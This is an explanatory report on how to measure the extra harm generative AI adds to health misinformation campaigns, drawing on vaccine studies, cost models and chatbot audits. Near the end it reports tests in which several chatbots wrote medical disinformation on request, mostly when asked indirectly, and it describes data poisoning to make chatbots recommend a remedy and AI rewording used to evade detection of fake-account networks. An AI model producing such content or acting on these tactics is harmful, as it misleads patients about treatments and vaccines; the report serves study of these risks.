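# Measuring How Much AI Helps Health Misinformation Campaigns

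## What counts as uplift to a health misinformation campaign

Health misinformation means false or misleading claims about health, whatever the speaker's intent. A parent who repeats in good faith that vaccines cause autism spreads it, and so does a trader who sells a cancer "cure" knowing that it does nothing. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people who spread such claims have had cheap access to generative AI, which learns patterns from existing data and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. They now use it to write posts, make videos of doctors who do not exist and run chatbots. Showing that this happens is easier than measuring how much it changes what the public sees, believes and does, which depends on what it is compared with.

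### Misinformation, campaigns and campaigners

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of misinformation. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. The report's own definition covers information whose claims conflict with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time, so whether a post counts as misinformation can change as the evidence does. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the accepted view was that the virus spread on surfaces, and the consensus later moved to transmission through the air, so the same post could change category within months.

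The committee left intent out of its definition of misinformation because a speaker's intent becomes very hard to establish once many people have repeated a claim. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowing it to be false. Misinformation is the more useful term for measuring effects, since a reader who believes a false claim about a vaccine is just as wrong whether its author lied or made a mistake.

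A campaign is a sustained, organised effort to spread health misinformation for money, a cause or a state. The Genesis II Church of Health and Healing, run by a Florida family, sold a bleach solution as a cure for cancer, autism and COVID-19. The makers of the 2016 film *Vaxxed* toured the United States to promote their claim that health officials had hidden a link between the measles vaccine and autism. States use campaigns to weaken or embarrass rivals, as when the Soviet KGB planted newspaper stories in the 1980s that the American military had created HIV. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) names commercial promoters of unproven remedies and state-sponsored actors among those who can now flood digital spaces with tailored messages at minimal cost. Because the three older campaigns ran without generative AI, measuring its uplift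 requires comparing what a campaign can do with it and without it.

### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the difference between what a campaign achieves with AI and what the same campaign would have achieved without it. Researchers cannot directly observe the outcome without AI, called the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from an experiment or from a comparable campaign that did not use AI.

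"Uplift" has no settled meaning in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards in experiments on AI use, lists several uses of the term. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute reserved the term for help that bad actors get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to the improvement of one model version over the last. The paper itself defines uplift as positive. In this report, uplift can also be zero or negative, because a campaign may well do worse with AI than without it.

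*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evidence by more than 100 experts, defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who do a task with AI and people who do it with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. This method works well for tasks a volunteer can finish in a laboratory. But a campaign's results are changes in what other people believe and do, so an experiment in which volunteers write twice as many false articles with AI measures only the first step.

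Capability, meaning what a model can do, is easily mistaken for uplift. A model that writes a convincing article against vaccination adds little to a campaign that already employs an equally skilled writer. Bengio and colleagues tabulate an experiment with 25,982 participants in which AI-written text on policy issues moved opinion by 9 percentage points (for example, from 40% to 49%) and human-written text moved it by 8. The 9 points measure the model's persuasive capability, and the 1-point difference is its uplift over a human writer.

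A campaign can also use AI without getting any uplift from it. An anti-vaccine page that starts posting AI images in the middle of a measles outbreak will probably gain followers with or without the images, because more people are looking for news about measles. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly warns that AI use and better results can appear together in a workplace even when the AI caused none of the improvement.

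AI can also save a campaign money. A seller who replaces a copywriter with a chatbot subscription has more money left over, but the public may see exactly what it would have seen before. Whether the saving leads to uplift depends on how the seller uses the money.

### From production to behaviour

A false claim harms someone's health only after several steps. Someone has to produce the item, and people have to see it, which is called exposure. The item's reach is the number of people who see it or the total number of views. Some of those people then have to change a belief and act on the new one, by refusing a vaccine or buying a powder. Most of the audience drops out along the way. They scroll past, disbelieve the claim, or believe it but get vaccinated anyway because an employer insists. Generative AI most obviously helps with production, while the later steps depend on other people.

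A simple formula joins the steps:

impact = Σ (views of an item × persuasive effect per view)

The sum covers all the items in a campaign. Persuasive effect is the average change in a belief, intention or action caused by seeing an item once. Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts applied this reasoning to vaccine headlines on Facebook. In MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), Allen says that potential harm "results from the combination of persuasion and exposure."

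Without AI, a hypothetical campaign against a vaccine publishes 100 items a month at $50 each, for a total of $5,000. Each item gets 10,000 views, for a million views in all. Each view lowers the average viewer's chance of intending to get vaccinated by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, so the campaign talks 100 people a month out of the vaccine.

Suppose the campaign then adopts AI and goes from publishing 100 items a month at $50 each to 200 at $5 each. Its followers have no more time than before and the platform shows them no more of its posts, so views per item halve to 5,000 and total views stay at one million. If the AI items are as persuasive as the old ones, the campaign still persuades 100 people. Uplift is zero, even though output doubled and the monthly cost fell from $5,000 to $1,000.

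| Scenario | Items | Views per item | Effect per view (percentage points) | People persuaded | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 100 | – |
| AI, views per item halve | 200 | 5,000 | 0.010 | 100 | 0 |
| AI, views per item hold | 200 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 200 | +100 |
| AI, views per item fall by three quarters | 200 | 2,500 | 0.010 | 50 | −50 |
| AI, views halve, items persuade better | 200 | 5,000 | 0.012 | 120 | +20 |
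| AI, views halve, items persuade worse | 200 | 5,000 | 0.008 | 80 | −20 |

Views per item would stay the same if the campaign found new audiences for the extra posts, in another language or on another platform. They could fall by three quarters if followers got annoyed and muted the account. Each item might be more persuasive if the campaign tests many wordings and keeps the best, or less persuasive if viewers notice the synthetic voice. These factors multiply, so if the effect per view is close to zero, ten times the reach will still have almost no effect.

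The campaign can spend the $4,000 it saved on reaching more people. If it buys advertising at $10 per thousand views, it gets another 400,000 views and persuades another 40 people. This is usually how cheaper production leads to more influence, and the size of the effect depends on how much of the budget went on production. Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing content often costs more than making it. A campaign that spends $5,000 on writing and $45,000 on distribution frees up only 8% of its budget when writing costs fall by $4,000.

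The formula is rough. It counts every view as a new chance to persuade, although a person convinced by the first post cannot be convinced again by the tenth. It also does not account for who sees the posts. Doubling the posts that reach committed followers may not change vaccination rates, while far fewer views among undecided parents could lower them considerably. If an experiment measured stated intentions, the number of people who actually skip the vaccine will probably be smaller than the formula suggests.

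### Displacement

In the worked example, the campaign's new posts took views from its own old ones, but they can also take views from other people's posts. Displacement means that AI-made items draw views away from human-made misinformation instead of adding new views. When those views come from other people's misinformation, the campaign can gain views without an equal increase in harm to the public.

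Suppose that views per item stay the same, so the campaign gains a million extra views and turns 100 more people against a vaccine. Suppose also that 700,000 of those views come from people who would otherwise have watched a rival's equally persuasive video against the same vaccine. The rival now turns 70 fewer people, so the campaign's uplift is still 100, but only 30 more people overall have turned against the vaccine. If those 700,000 views had instead come from a clinic's equally persuasive video encouraging vaccination, the public would be worse off by 170 people, counting the 100 whom the campaign turned and the 70 whom the clinic would have persuaded.

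Even an accurate study of one campaign's audience cannot settle what AI has done to public health. On the demand-side view, people's appetite for misinformation limits how much they consume, so most of the extra AI-made material should replace similar material.

### Hard cases

Suppose a man who sells mushroom powder for diabetes could never have paid for a video, but AI now makes him one with a doctor in a white coat. Without AI he would have written a few posts for his existing customers, so nearly the whole effect of the video counts as uplift. This holds even if the AI video persuades slightly less well than a professionally filmed advertisement, because he was never going to have the filmed one. The uplift exists because AI lowered the price of a video to something he could pay. Similarly, if someone would not have started a campaign at all without AI, the campaign's whole effect counts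 as uplift.

An activist writes an article in English claiming that the HPV vaccine makes girls infertile, and has a chatbot translate it into Polish, Portuguese and Tagalog. AI contributed none of the claims, but it still provides uplift if Polish readers see an article they would not otherwise have seen. The uplift is the article's effect on those readers minus the effect that bilingual volunteers or older free translation software would have achieved. The case also shows why the share of misinformation that is AI-generated is a poor measure of uplift. A researcher searching for AI-written falsehoods could easily miss the translated article, yet would count an AI-written post that merely replaced a human-written one.

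Chatbots can also give wrong health advice when no campaign is involved. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. The best-known attempt to measure this kind of error is an audit in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The questions included whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for one's health, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so, according to CIDRAP's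 *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly steer a lay user towards ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

That figure is old, and it is probably too high for everyday use because the researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski put 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination to four chatbots, which got between 86% and 98% of them right (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*). In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model tested rejected all eleven myths. Both tests covered only vaccines, one of the topics on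 which the chatbots in the 2025 audit had done best, so we can't tell from them how much nutrition advice has improved.

Accidental health errors by a chatbot are not uplift, because there is no campaign whose results with and without AI could be compared. The fair comparison is with what the same person would have learned from a search engine, a friend or a doctor, which tests the product's reliability. Errors that someone causes on purpose can count as uplift. DeVerna and colleagues warn of data poisoning, in which adversaries publish false claims on websites so that models absorb them in training. A remedy seller who uses data poisoning to get a chatbot to recommend the remedy has gained a new channel, and each answer that repeats the claim counts as a view.

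### The judgement to test

Bengio and colleagues, writing about influence and manipulation in general, report that AI systems in experiments change people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do, and can match experts in static text. Outside the laboratory, they find documented cases of people using AI to manipulate others, but little systematic evidence that this is widespread or that it works better than what people make by hand. They think such use may grow as models improve. When AI companies investigated covert influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had widely shared the output.

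The authors are more confident about volume. They think AI has likely contributed to the sustained high level of influence operations, because several groups have used it to scale up. This finding covers only the number of items in the formula and leaves views and effect per view open. They also mention that only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated, though this figure excludes AI-made content that nobody recognised.

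Besides the cost of distribution, the paper gives two reasons why persuasion may be harder in life than in an experiment: people have more to lose by changing their minds, and they hear competing views. Both reasons are plausible for vaccines, where a patient can ask a nurse, but look weaker for a cheap supplement bought on a whim. The evidence behind the judgement ends in December 2025, and none of the seven experiments in the paper's table is about health.

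## How much health misinformation changed behaviour before generative AI

The harm generative AI adds to health misinformation depends partly on how much the misinformation was already changing behaviour. A tool that makes misinformation 10% more effective does far more harm if the misinformation was already keeping millions of people from a vaccine than if it was keeping away a few thousand. The most thorough estimate of this baseline covers content about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

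### Vaccine links on Facebook

In *Science* in May 2024, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated how much headlines on Facebook changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They measured the effect of individual headlines, predicted the effect of thousands more, and multiplied each prediction by the headline's views on Facebook.

The main experiments had 18,725 American participants in all. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes them most fully. In the first, 8,603 people on Lucid, an online survey platform, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing the post, they answered questions about their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing a single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect was about the same across gender,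 age and party, but it varied a lot between items, and false items were not always harmful.

To find out what made a headline harmful, the researchers ran a second experiment with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that had been widely shared on Facebook. Separate raters scored each headline on whether it was surprising, plausible or familiar, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested the vaccine was good or bad for health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how much a headline lowered people's intentions to get vaccinated. Whether the article came from a mainstream or a low-quality website made no significant difference. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how harmful each headline made the vaccine seem.

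Allen and colleagues then studied 13,206 links about the COVID-19 vaccine, each of which Facebook users had publicly shared more than 100 times. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict each link's persuasive effect, and took the view counts from a dataset that Facebook released to researchers.

The links had 2.7 billion views in total, of which 8.7 million, or 0.3%, went to links that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". Facebook users saw it 54.9 million times, more than six times as often as all the flagged links together. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan points out that most people on social media never click through to the article.

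According to CIDRAP's news story on the paper, this multiplication shows that flagged misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Vaccine-skeptical content that nobody had flagged, often factually accurate but suggesting that the vaccine was harmful, lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. As a rough check on the smaller figure, 8.7 million views spread over about 233 million US Facebook users come to 0.037 views each, and 0.037 times 1.5 points is a little over 0.05.

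In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have got vaccinated if Facebook had not shown them this content. Allen calls the figure "back-of-the-envelope" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). If vaccination intentions fell by 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users, about 5.4 million people would have lost the intention to get vaccinated. The estimate of 3 million therefore implies that slightly more than half of them went without the vaccine.

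The experiments measured people's stated intentions in a survey, not whether they got vaccinated, and the researchers inferred the effects of 13,206 headlines from the 130 they tested. The ratio of 46 to 1 is also uncertain, because fact-checkers do not check every false story, and the ones they missed could have been counted as unflagged. Websites with a poor record for accuracy drew 5.1% of the views, seventeen times the share that flagged stories drew, and some of their stories were presumably false. The dataset also left out videos, photos and text posts uploaded directly to Facebook. The estimate of total harm is therefore a lower bound, and the ratio is too high if outright falsehoods were more common in memes and videos than in news links.

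### What more false posts would add

Even so, the ratio gives a useful first estimate of what AI could add. If the impact of flagged misinformation is 1 unit, that of vaccine-skeptical content is 46, for a total of 47. If AI doubled the views of flagged misinformation, the total would rise to 48, or by about 2%, assuming the persuasive effect per view stayed the same and the added views displaced nothing.

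| Scenario | Flagged misinformation | Vaccine-skeptical content | Total | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 1 | 46 | 47 | – |
| Flagged misinformation doubles | 2 | 46 | 48 | 2% |
| Flagged misinformation grows tenfold | 10 | 46 | 56 | 19% |
| Vaccine-skeptical content grows by a tenth | 1 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 10% |

A rise of 2% would still affect many people. If vaccination intentions fell by another 0.05 percentage points across 233 million users, about 117,000 fewer people would intend to get vaccinated. If slightly more than half of them then skipped the vaccine, about 65,000 vaccinations would be missed. But to double the total harm through flagged misinformation alone, AI would have to multiply views of it by 48.

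AI can also produce accurate but misleading content. When a country vaccinates tens of millions of people in a few months, some will die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. A campaign could have a language model search local news for such deaths and write an alarming headline for each one. Every headline would be true, so fact-checkers would have little to flag. This matters because Allen and colleagues attribute the low reach of flagged links partly to Facebook pushing them down users' feeds. The campaign also wouldn't need a newspaper's name, because a headline's source made no significant difference to its effect on readers. As the table shows, increasing views of vaccine-skeptical content by a tenth would do more than four times as much extra harm as doubling views of flagged content.

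The objection is right about persuasion, but it assumes that the campaign already has an audience. The *Tribune* story reached a large share of American Facebook users because a big newspaper published it and many people shared it. Writing the headline was already easy in 2021, but a new page with no followers could have published the same words and had a few hundred views. So AI could add much more harm through accurate but misleading stories than through fabricated ones, if the campaign can get people to see them.

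Some of the disagreement over how much misinformation matters is about what counts as misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (APA) by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), counts the *Tribune* headline, because it implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor when nobody had evidence for that. By that definition, health misinformation did a good deal of harm on Facebook in early 2021, but it did very little if the term covers only what fact-checkers flagged.

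### Experiments on vaccination intentions

Before Allen's work, the best-known experiment was a randomised trial by Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues in the UK and the US. Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* reports that the team surveyed 8,000 people in September 2020. In each country, 3,000 people saw misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and 1,000 saw factual information about a COVID-19 vaccine. Beforehand, 54.1% of the British and 42.5% of the American participants said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After people saw the misinformation, those shares fell by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points respectively.

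That is about four times the effect Allen and colleagues found, but the participants saw five items instead of one, or a little over one point per item if the effects simply added up. The trial also counted only people who said "definitely", so anyone who moved to a hesitant yes counted as a loss. No vaccine was available yet, so participants answered without the information about real vaccines that they would have a few months later.

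The survey's wording may also have raised the figure. The survey asked participants after each item whether it had made them less inclined to get vaccinated. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* that repeating this question may have contributed to the effect. Larson has said that the trial could not reproduce a real social media environment.

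Other experiments found smaller effects. For *Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (2021), Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy recruited 3,746 readers of an Irish news site in May 2020 and showed them invented stories about COVID-19 among true ones. People who read that Ireland's forthcoming contact-tracing app had privacy problems were 5% less willing to download it. A story about drug companies hiding a vaccine's side effects did not significantly change readers' intention to get vaccinated. Greene writes in Nieman Lab's *Does reading fake news actually change people's behavior?* (2021) that some participants wrongly remembered having heard the app story before, and that they were 7% less likely to say they would download the app than people who had read the story without "remembering" it.

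De Saint Laurent and colleagues, including Greene and Murphy, then ran three experiments in June and July 2021 with people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. In the first, 1,269 participants each saw three headlines. For some, one of the three was a fabricated anti-vaccine story, such as a report that a Pfizer whistleblower had been in a suspicious car crash. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average intention to get vaccinated was 4.99 among people who saw a fabricated story and 4.96 among those who saw only neutral news. The second experiment used true anti-vaccine headlines, such as ones about blood clots, which also made no difference.

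In the third experiment, some participants saw the same false headline twice, about three days apart. They rated it as more accurate than people who saw it once did (2.56 against 2.18 on a five-point scale), but they were no less willing to get vaccinated. Across participants, believing a false headline did not correlate with intending to get the vaccine. Someone can believe that a company hid a side effect and still think the vaccine is safer than the disease.

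These experiments were too small to rule out the 1.5-point fall that Allen and colleagues measured. Timing may also explain part of the difference. By June 2021, vaccines had been in the news for more than six months, and the researchers suggest that most participants had already made up their minds. If so, misinformation would do most of its damage early, while people are still forming a view. A campaign would then gain by getting its version out in the first days of a health scare, which AI could help it do.

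Van der Linden and colleagues, who reviewed this literature for the APA, find that misinformation typically has very large effects on what people believe, considerably smaller effects on their attitudes, and on average a small effect on what they intend to do. They class the decline Loomba found as small too. A study of AI-written text that measures only whether readers believed it may therefore find a large effect even if their intentions barely changed.

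### From intention to behaviour

People do not always do what they tell surveys they will do. In *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior*, Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk (2022) asked a representative sample of 918 people in Poland about their vaccination plans in February 2021 and went back to them in August. By then, many who had been against the vaccine or undecided had been vaccinated.

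In another Polish study, *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of people who had said they would get vaccinated did so, as did 56% of the undecided and 22% of those who had said they would not. Uptake can also fall short of intentions. In *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination*, 220 of the 316 healthcare professionals who intended to have a flu vaccine had one (69.6%), as did 31 of the 231 who did not intend to.

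If misinformation makes 100 willing people undecided, and they then behave like the undecided Poles, about 56 of them get vaccinated instead of 96 or 97, which is about 40 fewer vaccinations. With the flu figures, if 100 people who intend to have the vaccine stop intending to, there are about 56 fewer vaccinations. Both are probably overestimates. Someone who is still undecided after months of worry is likely to be harder to win back than someone who has just read one bad headline, and the headline's effect may wear off before the appointment. As a rough rule, the fall in vaccinations is about half the measured fall in vaccination intentions. The Facebook estimate of 3 million missed vaccinations already includes a reduction of about that size.

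### Correlations with real vaccination rates

Another approach is to compare places instead of running a survey experiment. Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022), in *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, collected 55 million tweets about vaccines from January to March 2021 and worked out where about 1.67 million of the users lived. For each US state, they calculated the average share of people's vaccine tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. States with more of this misinformation had fewer vaccinations per day, even after the researchers adjusted for politics, and more people there told surveys they would not get vaccinated. The pattern for hesitancy also held across 548 counties. Predicted vaccine uptake was about 20% lower in the states with the most misinformation than in those with the least.

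Hesitant people are more likely to post vaccine misinformation, so a county full of sceptics would produce both the tweets and the low vaccination rate even if the tweets persuaded nobody. To test the direction of influence, Pierri and colleagues checked whether earlier misinformation helped predict later hesitancy better than past hesitancy alone did, a method called Granger causality. It did at county level, with a lag of two to six days, but only weakly at state level. A local scare, such as a death after a vaccination, could produce the same pattern by setting off a burst of tweets within hours and showing up in surveys a few days later. They say that their analysis does not demonstrate causation, and they counted what people shared without knowing who saw it. The 20% difference is far larger than one would expect misleading tweets to cause, given the experiments, so much of it probably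 reflects existing differences between the states.

### Two cases of measured behaviour

Fewer studies measure what people actually did. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an Italian study that found news coverage of the false link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism reduced childhood immunisation. Two American cases from 2025 allow a closer look. Generative AI was already in wide use by then, but the claims came from famous people speaking in public.

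On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol (acetaminophen, or paracetamol), saying it would raise their babies' risk of autism. Doctors and scientists quickly said the data did not support this. Over the following months, orders of the drug for pregnant women in emergency rooms fell by 10%, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Pregnant women in ERs took less Tylenol after Trump autism warning* (2026). Orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change. The comparison makes the result convincing because a shortage or a new hospital policy would probably have affected both groups. The fall reached 20% in one week and then faded, The Spokesman-Review reports, possibly because medical organisations had publicly contradicted the president.

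The same briefing promoted leucovorin, a form of folinic acid, as a treatment for autism. Prescriptions for children rose steeply, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). That rise is harder to attribute to misinformation, because regulators had said they would approve the drug.

In January 2025, the actor Mel Gibson said on Joe Rogan's podcast that three friends with stage IV cancer had recovered after taking ivermectin and fenbendazole, two antiparasitic drugs. Clips from the interview got tens of millions of views. Ivermectin prescriptions doubled in the following months, according to UCLA Health's *Ivermectin prescriptions more than doubled after a celebrity endorsed it*. CIDRAP's *Cancer patients seek unproven antiparasitic treatments after actor's podcast appearance* reports that cancer patients' prescriptions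 for ivermectin and a related antiparasitic drug rose to two and a half times their earlier level.

So misleading health claims can change what people do within weeks, and on a national scale. But an anonymous campaign has no president or film star to promote its claims. The behaviour was also easy to change, since a pregnant woman can simply decline a painkiller and a patient can ask a doctor for a cheap pill. The 10% fall in Tylenol orders is better evidence of what an extremely well-known speaker can achieve than of what an ordinary campaign achieved before AI.

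### What the averages leave out

An experiment that shows people one headline and asks one question cannot measure the effect of seeing such headlines for years. People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before, even if they know it is false, and van der Linden and colleagues report that belief rises most over the first few repetitions. The test with two viewings found no change in intentions, but two viewings in three days is far less exposure than a feed that repeats the same claim every morning. Allen and colleagues' method adds up the effects of single views, so it also misses the effect of repetition. Their total could therefore be too low, unless most repeat views went to people who were already convinced.

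Averages also hide how unevenly people see misinformation. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite research on Twitter during the 2016 US election, in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. If views of Facebook's flagged vaccine links had been as concentrated in 2021, about 2.3 million people would have accounted for 7 million of the 8.7 million views, or about three each. At 1.5 points per view, their vaccination intentions would have dropped by about 4.5 points, while the average drop across all users would still have been 0.05 points. This concentration would matter most if many of those 2.3 million people were undecided parents in the same few towns, where the headlines could help start an outbreak.

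Measles shows why even a small or local fall in vaccination can be dangerous. Greene notes that childhood vaccination rates fell by only about 10% after the autism scare of the early 2000s, and that measles cases then rose sharply. In Samoa, two children died in July 2018 after nurses mistakenly mixed their MMR vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Anti-vaccine campaigners publicised the deaths on Facebook, and measles vaccination coverage fell to 31%. The outbreak that began in September 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a population of 200,000, according to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*. Nobody can say how much of the fall in coverage the campaigners caused, because the two deaths would have frightened parents anyway.

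Health misinformation may also reduce trust in institutions, a harm that questions about a particular vaccine can miss. *Development of a Conceptual Framework of Health Misinformation During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review of earlier reviews, lists lower trust in governments, health institutions and scientists among the reported effects. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read a COVID-19 conspiracy theory trusted institutions less afterwards. A person who has lost trust in doctors may get this year's flu vaccine out of habit and then ignore a cancer screening letter three years later, an effect that a ten-minute experiment would not detect.

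Finally, almost all of these experiments are about vaccines, and mostly about one vaccine. A person who puts off a COVID-19 vaccine in February can still have it in June, as many undecided Poles did, but a patient who spends those four months taking ivermectin for a treatable tumour may find that it can no longer be treated. If a video persuaded 100 healthy young adults to skip a COVID-19 vaccine, probably none of them would die as a result, whereas if it persuaded 100 cancer patients to turn down surgery that would have cured them, dozens could. Very few people in a general audience have cancer, so an experiment on the general public could find an average effect close to zero even if some cancer patients would die from following the video's advice.

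## Cost, output and the persuasiveness of AI-written messages

Before generative AI, a campaign that wanted a hundred false articles about a vaccine had to write them or pay someone else to. A language model can now write them in about an hour. That lets the campaign publish more articles, and it may change how convincing each one is. Researchers have measured both effects, though more often in politics than in health.

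### What AI makes cheaper

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much a propagandist would save by having a language model write short social media posts. Without a model, a post costs the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written per hour. Musser took both numbers from press reports about Russian "troll farms", whose staff post propaganda from fake accounts. The staff earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote between 5 and 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

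With a model, the worker stops writing and reviews drafts instead, throwing out the bad ones. The model saves money when

(w/αL + c) / p < w/L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts the worker can write by hand in an hour, α is how many times faster the worker reviews a draft than writes a post, c is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Computing cost only about a cent per draft even in 2023, so the condition comes close to α > 1/p. If one draft in four is usable, the worker has to review more than four times as fast as they write.

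Suppose a worker earns $5 an hour and writes ten posts an hour, so each post costs 50 cents. If they can review AI drafts five times as fast, each draft costs 10 cents of their time plus a cent of computing. A finished post then costs 22 cents if half the drafts are usable. If only one in five is usable, it costs 55 cents, which is more than writing it by hand.

Nobody had measured review speed for propaganda, so Musser let it vary between 2 and 10 times writing speed and averaged over 10,000 combinations of assumptions. On average, AI became the cheaper option once about 25% of drafts were usable. At 75%, the cost of a post fell by more than two thirds, which would save over $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. Models have improved greatly since then, and a campaign that can tolerate occasional mistakes may skip the review, in which case a post costs about one cent instead of 44.

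Some governments run campaigns on that scale. By Musser's count, accounts linked to each of ten countries had posted at least 2 million fake tweets by the end of 2021. A mushroom powder seller who posts 1,000 times a year would save only about $300 at the same wages. If he spent that on advertising, he would win over three more people at the price and persuasion rate in the earlier worked example.

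The saving produces uplift only if the campaign was held back by a lack of money or volunteers' time. An anti-vaccine group that already posts as often as its followers will tolerate gains nothing from free drafts, but a group whose only writer has a full-time job might triple its output. Musser stresses that writing is just one of a campaign's costs, and that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 during the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week. That is two or three pieces per person, so either the count missed a great deal or the staff spent most of their time on something other than writing.

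Before AI, campaigns could already produce a large volume of posts cheaply by pasting the same message everywhere. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how "CopyPasta" campaigns use this repetition to make a message more believable. Each extra copy is almost free, so AI cannot save these campaigns much money, but it can reword every copy. Investigators often find networks of fake accounts by searching for identical text, so rewording should help the accounts avoid detection for longer. Musser's model leaves out this benefit, which may matter more to some campaigns than the savings on wages.

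### Mass-produced health articles

The best-known demonstration in health is a study by Bradley Menz and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used a chatbot to write 102 false blog articles about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes, and an image generator to make 20 realistic pictures in under two minutes, according to the review *Long COVID's Impact on Patients, Workers, & Society*. A person who needed an hour for each article would have taken two and a half working weeks. The researchers measured how much AI could write but did not test whether anyone would read or believe it, and the technology they used is now several generations old.

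*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots still write medical disinformation on request. In November 2025, the researchers put 90 requests to each of six chatbots. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism, that sunscreen causes cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Thirty requests asked for the false content plainly and sixty asked less directly. The researchers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without correction or disclaimer. They also compared the results of the plain requests with those of a similar test from 2023.

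| Chatbot | False content, plain requests (of 30) | False content, less direct requests (of 60) | Plain requests in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | Complied with some |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | Refused all |
| Gemini | 0 | 58 | Complied with some (as Bard) |
| Copilot | 14 | 46 | Refused all |
| Meta AI | 14 | 52 | Complied with some (an earlier Llama model) |
| Grok | 19 | 35 | Not tested |

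Across all six chatbots, 44% of the requests produced false health content. The results do not show steady improvement, since ChatGPT and Gemini got better at refusing plain requests but Copilot went from refusing all of them to complying with almost half. Copilot ran on GPT-5 and ChatGPT on GPT-5.1, two closely related models from OpenAI, so much of the difference probably comes from how each company set up its product. All of these models are now a year old, and a company can tighten or loosen its safeguards with any update.

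*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found a similar spread. Seven models received 50 requests each for health disinformation. They complied with 36% of requests at the first attempt and refused every further attempt in only 14% of cases. DeepSeek's two models, which anyone can download, eventually wrote 100% and 98% of the false items.

A campaigner needs only one model that complies, so perfect refusals from ChatGPT and Claude inconvenience campaigns more than they block them. In Musser's cost model, close monitoring of a private language model's users adds at most $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, or 2.5 cents a post, if a downloadable model is 90% as good.

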